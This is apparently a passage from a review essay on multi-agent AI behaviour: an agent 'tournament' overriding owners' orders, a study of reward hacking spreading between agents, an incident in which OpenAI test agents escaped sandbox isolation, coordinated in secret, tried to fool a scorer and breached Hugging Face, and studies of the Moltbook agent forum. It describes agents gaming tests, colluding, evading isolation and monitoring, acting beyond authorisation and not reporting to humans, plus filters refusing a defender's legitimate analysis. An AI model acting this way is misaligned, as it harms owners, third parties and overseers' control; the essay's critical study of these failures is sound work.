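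### The tournament

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a contest that nobody had suggested. They agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the version that performed best. The agent working in Rust expected its language to win. In its private reasoning, it described the proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to look as though it was choosing measures that favoured it. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up control of the code and abandoned their instructions.

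This was an inventive way to end a fight, and it needed no judge or enforcement. But two of the three owners did not get what they had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* treats this as the study's main lesson and argues that agents should not decide among themselves whether they have done what their owners wanted.

At least two owners were going to be disappointed, because one program on one server could not be in three languages. The problem is that the agents chose both the winner and the standard for choosing it. An owner might want TypeScript because the company's staff can maintain it, however fast the Rust version runs. The losing owners could even see the tournament as collusion, since their agents cooperated in a way they had not wanted.

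When agents call a truce and ask for a person, they leave that choice with the owners. Anthropic's 98% figure combines such truces with tournaments, without separate counts. The breakdown would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much freedom to give these agents, because only the truces respect the owners' authority.

### Whether better models coordinate better

Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". The results on intelligence are more mixed than this suggests. Newer models merged more of their code, usually settled conflicts sooner, and were better at working out which of four sources was lying.

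They also improved at pooling information. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

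Other results support Anthropic's conclusion. Mythos agents were among the most capable in the study, yet they often used force before negotiating. The agents that shared code best ran on Sonnet 5, from a smaller line of models than Opus or Mythos. Coordination seems to improve from one generation to the next, but not at the same rate as other abilities.

The study also cannot separate the effects of intelligence from those of training. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would move from elaborate prompts to training agents for teamwork. Sonnet 5's results could reflect such training, although Anthropic does not say so. How developers reward teamwork will matter too. Anderson warns that rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a shared task could teach agents to exaggerate their work or hide it from teammates who might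 take the credit.

The claim about alignment has less direct evidence, because the study did not compare each model's alignment alone with its behaviour in a group. Anthropic's other documents allow a rough comparison. Mythos 5 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on broad measures of individual alignment, yet had the highest truce rate in the conflict experiment. This fits the claim, but one pair of models is weak evidence. Anderson adds a theoretical reason, citing work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond which shows that a group of agents can be unwilling to accept human correction even when each agent is willing.

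Anthropic proposes, among other remedies, giving agents something like the reputations, courts and peer review that keep people honest. Each needs to be tested separately, because reputation scores and a court both left honest agents worse off in Ng and Shen's barter market.

Researchers could test the claim about alignment on Opus 5, a newer model that the August study did not include. In July 2026, Anthropic described it as its most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. If individual alignment were enough, Opus 5 agents with incompatible orders should avoid sabotage and refer the dispute to their owners. The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on how quickly teams work, but none on conflict or collusion between agents.

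## How cheating spreads between agents: a controlled study and the Hugging Face incident

The agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws read one another's findings and built on them. Reading one another's work can spread cheating as well as useful methods. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how often agents cheat after seeing a teammate do it. The 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it played. Four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

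### A test that only a cheat can pass

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a set of tests, one of which was wrong. Suppose the problem is to add up a list of numbers, and the faulty test expects 11 for the list 4, 6. A correct program returns 10 and fails that test. An agent can pass by adding a line that returns 11 for that list, but the instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs or tampering with the tests. The instructions also allowed an agent that could not complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why.

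Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed them. Cheats were therefore labelled "accepted" and correct programs "rejected". Vaid compared agents that saw an accepted cheat with agents that worked alone, saw an empty record or saw only honest work. Other groups saw the same cheat with a different label or no label.

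When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and so no agent had set an example. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Cheating rose to 44% (30 of 68) among lone agents given that sentence and fell to 6% (4 of 68) among team agents that had an empty record and were not given it.

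Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt the others. Vaid avoided this bias in another experiment by choosing what the record contained.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
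|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One cheater was enough to produce most of the effect, whereas the committed minorities in the naming game usually had to include several agents. But the two cases are not directly comparable, because the cheat passed a test that honest code could not, and a new name in the game had no advantage over the old one.

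Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may explain this, but mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the task.

### Why rejecting a cheat does little

Cheating can spread even when the system rejects it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated themselves. In another, the record also showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, but this reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

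Vaid's two explanations are that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or that it may simply show agents a method that works. Four groups from different experiments, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna, allow a rough comparison.

| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat and no sentence about acceptance | 6% |
| No cheat, but the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A cheat with no label and no sentence | 64% |
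| A cheat labelled "accepted", with the sentence | 96% |

Both explanations seem right, since either the method or the permission alone led to a lot of cheating. Peer pressure may matter less than the word "teammate" suggests. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, but 72 of 84 also did so when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

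Agents can still see how a rejected cheat works, so the obvious remedy is to remove it from the record. Vaid has not tested this, but the paper recommends that a system accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, which would not hinder honest agents as long as the hidden tests are correct.

### Habits, neighbours and warnings

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem, for which the record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The effect depended mostly on the agent's memory of the conversation, and an operator could largely prevent it by starting a new agent for each task. It is unclear how much useful knowledge would be lost by doing so.

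Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the agents that weren't planted cheated.

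These rates give a rough idea of how much the number of contacts matters. Let x be the share of the 191 agents that cheat. A quarter of all agents are always honest, so a neighbour picked at random cheats with a probability of about 0.75x. If each agent has k neighbours, cheating stops spreading when

x = 0.02 + 0.42 [1 − (1 − 0.75x)ᵏ]

The term in brackets is the chance that an agent has at least one cheating neighbour. Having one raises the agent's own chance of cheating from 2% to 44%. x settles at about 39% with six neighbours and about 5% with two. The calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that cheats are scattered at random and that a second cheating neighbour makes no difference. It suggests that limiting contacts could stop most of the spread, but would also hide most of the honest code.

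Warnings leave those contacts in place. In the networks, cheating reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In a smaller team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted in the record. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that had already been accepted. A message in the team's chat had an effect, but a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost none.

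A similar cheat spread through a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent discovered how to make false proofs pass the automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library so that agents could learn from one another. Agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

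### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Vaid controlled what the agents could see. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found one another without permission, and hundreds of them then attacked another company.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox. It had also relaxed some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The isolation failed, and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

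Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

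The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the group look better organised or better intentioned than it was. The broad outline is more reliable than the detailed counts because OpenAI published its own account of the same events.

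### From impossible tasks to a shared board

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages were among these. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

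The board began on 8 July, when an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents that came across the board were often excited, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the programs. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had been obtained. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check. Most of what the group did next, including the attack, was an attempt to fool the scorer they expected. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage.

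### Jobs, rules and sacrifices

The agent that had asked for help was running short of its budget (the amount of work it could do before OpenAI's system stopped it). When a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first handed over its notes. The second agent reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", and it sent out hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Other agents specialised in one part of the work or took over coordinating the attack.

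Sharing tools and files led to disputes, so the agents adopted rules about who owned a shared resource, when others had to wait ("HOLD") and how to block a plan ("VETO"). In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not answer. Another agent had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to replace the file. That agent looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it.

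Other agents took the rules less seriously. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages with digital keys, although at least one trusted a signature without checking it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues built signatures into their simulated town as part of a guardrail, whereas these agents introduced them to keep an unauthorised project running smoothly.

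Ownership, vetoes and signatures emerged as conventions within five days among agents whose operator had intended them to have no contact. These conventions would be welcome in a team with a legitimate task, so it is hard to argue that such groups need much freedom before useful forms of organisation appear. The case also shows that such organisation can serve a harmful goal.

Agents even risked their own tasks for the group. Some experiments could crash the agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. When one recruit hesitated, another agent told it that its task was already lost and that the result would save "hundreds", and the recruit went ahead. A different volunteer went silent after its test, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

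These sacrifices were often smaller than they seem. Many of the volunteers had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt because the experiment might spoil its chance of passing. Still, some agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents free-riding on the work of others.

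### Why agents joined the attack

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. Early on 11 July, one agent showed that it was possible to get into Hugging Face's systems, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. An AI classifier looked for the reasons agents joined, using the transcripts of 100 that did so during the busiest hour. It could assign more than one reason to each agent.

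| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever might be useful | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected the attack to help with their own tests, and fewer joined out of loyalty to the group.

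Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One dismissed the problem with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no authority to harm a real company's systems, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI also quotes agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Agents were sometimes oddly selective about which limits they observed. One agent taking part in the attack asked on the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and a second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person.

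No agent told a human about the cheating. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents thought reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board instead.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often does not "compose", meaning that a group may lack the safe properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. A simple example is a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers divided the work among Claude agents in pieces that looked harmless, so checking each agent's piece separately would not reveal the overall purpose.

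Numbers alone can also defeat a test of single agents. If each agent has a probability q of starting an unauthorised board, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose q is 1 in 10,000. A developer that tests 1,000 separate agents has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 20,000 agents running at once, the chance that at least one starts a board is about 86%, and the rest only need to find it. Vaid's results suggest that agents that seldom cheat alone may copy a cheat as soon as they see one.

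Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so the 1,200 were not a random sample. The board may have given them better tools and an excuse more than it changed their goals. That could also explain why none of them reported the attack.

The controlled experiments help here because Vaid chose which agents saw a cheat, and seeing one clearly changed their behaviour. But those agents only had to add a few lines to their own code, a much smaller step than attacking a company. The sudden rush on 11 July is also ambiguous, because agents learned at the same moment that the attack worked and that others were joining it. Most plausibly, a tendency to cheat determined which agents found the board, and the board then turned separate attempts at cheating into a joint attack that few of them could have managed alone.

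Training probably contributed to both steps. OpenAI's technical report describes cases in which training rewarded models for cheating or for probing their surroundings, which made such behaviour more likely later. OpenAI also trains its models to delegate work to one another through an official tool, and believes this taught them to collaborate without permission. In Anderson's terms, training for cooperation had favoured collusion. OpenAI now plans to teach its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

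The problem extends beyond one developer's training. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its records after the incident and found three unrelated cases of its AI doing the same thing. Anderson describes another case from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across test runs that were supposed to be separate. If models learn to seek one another out simply because it helps them complete hard tasks, changing how developers train them for teamwork will not be enough.

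### Isolation as a guardrail

Isolation was supposed to prevent agents from contacting other agents and influencing the outside world, two of the four kinds of freedom. OpenAI concludes that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can still reach services shared with other systems, and that no single control should be trusted. It is now adding separate layers of isolation. If two layers each independently fail one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000. But if they depend on the same service, a single flaw in that service can defeat both, so the second layer adds almost no protection.

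Tighter isolation can also increase the pressure on agents to escape. The first known message between agents was sent on 12 May, during training, when an agent asked whether another agent had a file that it needed but could not reach. The restriction had made the task impossible without giving the agent a reason to stop. OpenAI intends to reward models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely. Offering a way out in the instructions is not enough, however, since Vaid's experiments did so and most GPT-5.6 Luna agents ignored it after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.

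Erasing the agents' shared memory had little lasting effect. OpenAI wiped the earlier board by accident in early July while repairing the service that agents had overloaded, and agents set up a new one within days. Most of these agents ran on a model that had been in training while the old board existed. Starting a new conversation removed most of the habit in Vaid's experiments, but it cannot remove a habit learned in training.

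Monitoring alerts are useful only if staff are prepared to act on them. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But on 27 June, staff investigating an alert had already connected unusual activity to agents using an improvised message board, and decided there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

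Guardrails on the agents' inclinations may offer more protection than the sandbox did. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She is probably right about the long run, but a sandbox still matters for models whose motives nobody has tested, which are the ones developers most need to examine.

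### The company outside the experiment

Hugging Face neither ran the test nor owned any of the agents. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before it knew who was responsible, the company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI later established that its agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens.

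The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, though it predicts that the case will raise questions about liability. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' records and for $100 million in computing support for defence across its community. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when that article appeared.

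Guardrails also hindered the defence. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

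## Moltbook: a public forum for agents

OpenAI's agents had to improvise a message board because their operator had not meant them to meet. Moltbook is a public message board made for agents, launched by Matt Schlicht on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, with agents posting in topic communities, commenting on each other's posts and voting them up or down. People may read the site but not post. Meta bought it on 10 March.

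### The rules at launch and afterwards

An agent can join only after a person has set it up. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use tools on its owner's computer. As *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains, owners write text files that specify what the agent believes, how it talks and which topics it discusses, and some probably give their agents much more freedom than others. The agent then visits the forum automatically. Moltbook's instruction file set a minimum of four hours between visits and suggested topics, such as something the agent had helped its "human" with that day.

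Agents on Moltbook could write about almost anything, reply to anyone and start new communities. Because they ran on their owners' computers, some could also act on what they read, so the forum was far less isolated from the outside world than a simulated town.

Moltbook launched with two guardrails. Every post needed an access key belonging to a registered agent, and the agent's owner had to claim it with a public message on X. Neither guardrail showed that an agent had written a particular post, since a person with the key could post directly. The site did not limit how often an account could post or how many agents one person could register.

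Moltbook added further guardrails in February. After a security failure, it cancelled every access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. It then began asking accounts to solve a maths puzzle in garbled text, which a language model can read much faster than a person. But a person can write a script that passes the puzzle to a model, and *When Agents Talk* reports that people bypassed the verification to run large spam campaigns. Even a perfect puzzle would show only that a model was involved, not who decided what to post.

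### Human-looking statistics

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses the forum's first eight months, during which about 185,000 active agents wrote 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The analysis excludes posts that spam accounts had flooded. These made up 0.8% of posts but held about 10 million comments, roughly half the total.

The remaining activity looks much like activity on a human forum. Most posts get little attention, a few get a great deal, and interest in a post fades quickly.

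| Measure (each figure is an exponent) | Moltbook | Human platform |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of direct replies with discussion size | 1.03 | About 1 (Reddit) |
| Growth of upvotes with discussion size | 0.79 | About 1 (Reddit) |
| Spread of comments across posts | 2.22 | 1.7–1.9 (Reddit) |
| Spread of subscribers across communities | 2.40 | 1.86 (Reddit) |
| Fading of comment growth with a post's age | −1.23 | About −1 (Twitter) |

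For the two measures of spread, a higher exponent means very large values are rarer. If the pattern held exactly, about 6% of Moltbook posts with at least 100 comments would have at least 1,000, compared with 13–20% on Reddit. The true figure for Moltbook is probably lower, because a curve that falls faster fits the data better.

The clearest difference from Reddit is in the upvotes:

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

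Suppose posts with 10 comments average 8 upvotes. Posts with 100 times as many comments (1,000) would get 100^0.79, or about 38, times as many upvotes, for an average of about 304. On Reddit, where upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments, they would average about 800.

A general reluctance to upvote cannot explain this, because it would lower both averages by the same proportion. De Marzo and colleagues also ruled out downvotes, the author's standing, voting that ends before commenting does, and argumentative threads. The exponent stayed between 0.755 and 0.873 in every part of the data they checked, and its cause is still unknown.

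Moltbook's discussions also get wider without getting much deeper. Among those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically has three levels. Depth grows roughly as the number of comments to the power 0.1, so a discussion with ten times as many comments is only about 1.26 times as deep. Agents mostly reply to the original post and seldom to agents who have replied to them. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2.9% of commenting relationships in the first month were mutual, compared with the 20–30% that *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) gives as typical of human social networks.

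The forum also shrank quickly. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. By October, only a few dozen new agents became active each day, though the forum still received about 10,000 posts a day.

These regularities are emergent in the weak sense, since nobody planned them, but they are poor evidence that the agents learned from one another. A feed that ranks posts by score gives popular posts more readers, which can concentrate attention even if no agent's views change. Copying can also produce a good deal of structure, as *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found among short-lived agents without memory on a public wiki.

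### Interaction without influence

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked directly for learning in the form of socialisation, which they define as a change in an agent's behaviour that results from sustained contact with other agents. They converted every post up to 8 February into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. They then checked whether agents' posts shifted in meaning in response to other agents.

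One test concerned votes. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. If votes influence an agent, its next ten posts should be closer to the popular three and further from the unpopular three. Writing d for the distance between average positions, they calculated

NP = [d(next, unpopular) − d(now, unpopular)] − [d(next, popular) − d(now, popular)]

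where "now" is the current ten posts and "next" is the following ten. If the next posts are 0.03 further from the unpopular ones and 0.05 closer to the popular ones, NP is 0.08. The actual scores clustered around zero. They looked almost the same as scores computed after shuffling the votes at random among an agent's posts, so agents did not seem to write more of what had been popular.

Another test compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. Its later posts became no more similar to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. Agents' topics changed only modestly over time, and least among the most active agents.

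No lasting leaders appeared either, because the most influential accounts changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, but only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts.

Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence". Their data cover less than two weeks of a chaotic launch, and two accounts wrote about 18% of the comments. Such accounts may be simple scripts that would not adapt to anyone. The vectors also mainly capture topic and wording, so the tests might not have detected an agent learning a useful trick from another.

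Li, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, a longer study that followed 42 communities over 100 days. The average difference between two communities' vocabularies rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52 on a standard measure, yet long-standing agents did not become more alike. Newcomers tended to join communities whose language already resembled theirs, and agents that fitted in stayed longer. The communities therefore developed distinct identities without their members having to change.

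This sorting was uneven. Of the 42 communities, 12 became significantly more uniform and eight became significantly less so. Votes may have reinforced the sorting, but only slightly. A post whose cosine similarity to its community's average was 0.1 higher had a score about 3% higher.

Feng and colleagues interpret the forum as more social. An AI judge found at least one recurring style of post in 130 of 189 communities, which they treat as evidence of local norms. However, agents that already wrote in similar styles could have joined the same communities, without any agent learning a style there. Feng and colleagues also report that agents posted more after their most upvoted post. But the forum was busiest near its launch, so an agent's most upvoted post may often have been an early one, with more posts after it than before it even if upvotes had no effect.

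### Why freedom was not enough

Moltbook is strong evidence that freedom alone doesn't produce useful emergent behaviour. Agents in the naming game had much less freedom but formed conventions because they earned points for matching, and OpenAI's agents developed shared rules while trying to get past the same test. Moltbook had far more agents, and they could say almost anything, but most had no common task and nothing to gain from agreeing.

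The models and settings differ too much for this to be a controlled comparison, but one episode on Moltbook fits the explanation. A scheme called mbc-20 let agents create tokens by posting a short piece of code. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of these posts, 96% of all posts that day. Thousands of accounts quickly did the same thing once there was something to gain, although their owners may have told them to and the tokens had no obvious use.

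Limited memory may be another reason, since an agent cannot learn from votes it does not remember. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* describes the agents as responding mainly to their standing instructions and the current thread, without an explicit memory of their own past. The studies disagree, however. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* lists memory among the features that distinguish Moltbook from earlier agent societies, and OpenClaw lets owners give an agent a memory file.

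Agents may also be bad at working out unwritten rules. In *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer has to infer what a community permits from how its members behave and what they punish. Strong models largely followed norms once someone stated them, but struggled to infer them from other agents' behaviour. If the same is true on a forum, a short written rule could do more to create shared behaviour than months of unguided interaction.

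Moltbook's suggested topics offer a little evidence that guidance can help. In Ning Li's data, posts on suggested topics averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts, and were much less likely to be promotional. Some of the upvote gap may come from timing, because average upvotes fell as the forum filled with posts, and early posts may have followed the suggestions more often.

### Telling agents from their owners

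Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to discover consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism and declare humanity obsolete. These posts would be remarkable examples of emergence if the agents had produced them on their own. Ning Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to find out whether they had by looking at when the agents posted.

The method relies on OpenClaw's automatic visits, which should make an agent post at fairly regular intervals if left alone. A person can prompt the agent at any time, which would make the gaps between posts less regular. Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a score of 0.16, and gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 20 and 3 hours give 1.5.

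Li treats scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of agents had posted too rarely to classify.

This method probably counts too few agents as autonomous, because an agent can decide on each visit whether to post. Suppose an agent visits on a perfect schedule and posts with probability p each time. Its score is then

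√(1 − p)

which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on one visit in four scores 0.87 and counts as ambiguous, even if no person ever intervenes. An outage can distort the score further. Twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours give 1.44, so an entirely automatic agent would count as human-influenced if the calculation included the outage.

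Li tests the method mainly against the shutdown that followed the security failure. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when the forum restarted, so Li expected agents under close human control to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

There are several problems with this check:

- The 36.9% comes from an earlier version of the paper, which used less data and a looser threshold. The newer version's own overall figure is 54.8%, which makes the gap much smaller.
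- The newer version also reports that the autonomous share jumped from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it. It explains this by saying that automatic agents returned before people did, which is the opposite of the claim the check is supposed to support.
- Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. Data from Li, Li and Zhou show nearly 20,000 agents interacting on 2 February, when the forum should still have been offline by those times.

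Other evidence has also weakened. In the earlier version, agents with irregular timing were more likely to post promotional content and to have owners with no followers on X, but neither link was significant in the larger dataset. Li now treats timing, content and ownership as separate signs of human involvement, which may be right, but they no longer corroborate one another.

The timing of viral posts is not decisive either. Li traced six viral themes and could classify the first author in four of them. Three of these authors posted at irregular intervals, one was ambiguous, and none was clearly autonomous. But if 15.3% of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four would contain no autonomous agents about half the time.

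There are better reasons to think that people steered many of the viral posts. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, traced several famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. For a time, the security failure let anyone post as any agent. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found activity peaked during North American and European business hours, whereas automatic visits should be spread more evenly over the day. The phrase "my human", which many readers found touching or sinister, appeared in Moltbook's instruction file.

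Li's most convincing result, which does not depend on classifying agents, is that four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments collected up to 5 February, or 32%. Nearly all of their comments appeared on a single day, when the busiest account averaged roughly one every two seconds. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. That looks like a script, though it is less clear that one person ran it, because the comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents.

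A cap on comments per hour would have stopped the flood while barely affecting an agent that visits every four hours. It would have worked whether a person or an agent was responsible. An operator can therefore deal with some harmful behaviour without first finding out who is behind it.

Researchers studying emergence cannot avoid that problem so easily. Even perfect timing data would show only when an agent acted without prompting, and an agent that posts exactly every four hours may be repeating opinions its owner wrote for it. Researchers could better test a method by running their own agents on the forum, prompting some by hand and leaving others alone. They would then know which agents had been prompted and could measure how often the method misclassifies them.

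### Warnings without enforcement

A forum might need fewer formal guardrails if agents discouraged one another's risky behaviour. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for such discouragement in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They searched for words and phrases such as "run", "must" and "how to" to find posts that might lead another agent to act, and found 7,173 (18.4%). They then searched the comments for warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this".

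Warnings made up a larger share of comments on these posts than on other posts, while insults were rare on both. Manik and Wang see this as an early form of social regulation. Most comments were neutral, however, and agreement was more common than warnings overall.

The keyword method is crude enough to count "You should read more poetry" as a post that might prompt action, so 18.4% is not the share of posts that were dangerous. Because there were far fewer comments than posts, at least 85% of posts had no comment in the data and therefore no warning. The researchers also did not know whether any agent followed an instruction or changed its mind after a warning. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but the agents there were working on the same problem and saw the warnings in time.

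The token posts are a harder test because they spread into communities unrelated to tokens. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in unrelated communities, and 305 of these posts (34%) were complaints. One objected that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some complaints came from communities that the token posts had not reached, which suggests that agents were objecting to more than spam in their own communities.

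These complaints look like an informal norm, but the agents did little to enforce it. The first month had almost 600,000 token posts, or about 2,000 for every complaint. Downvotes, the one sanction agents had, made up about 0.3% of votes over the forum's first eight months. As in the simulated towns without enforcement, agents could object to bad behaviour but had no reliable way to stop it.

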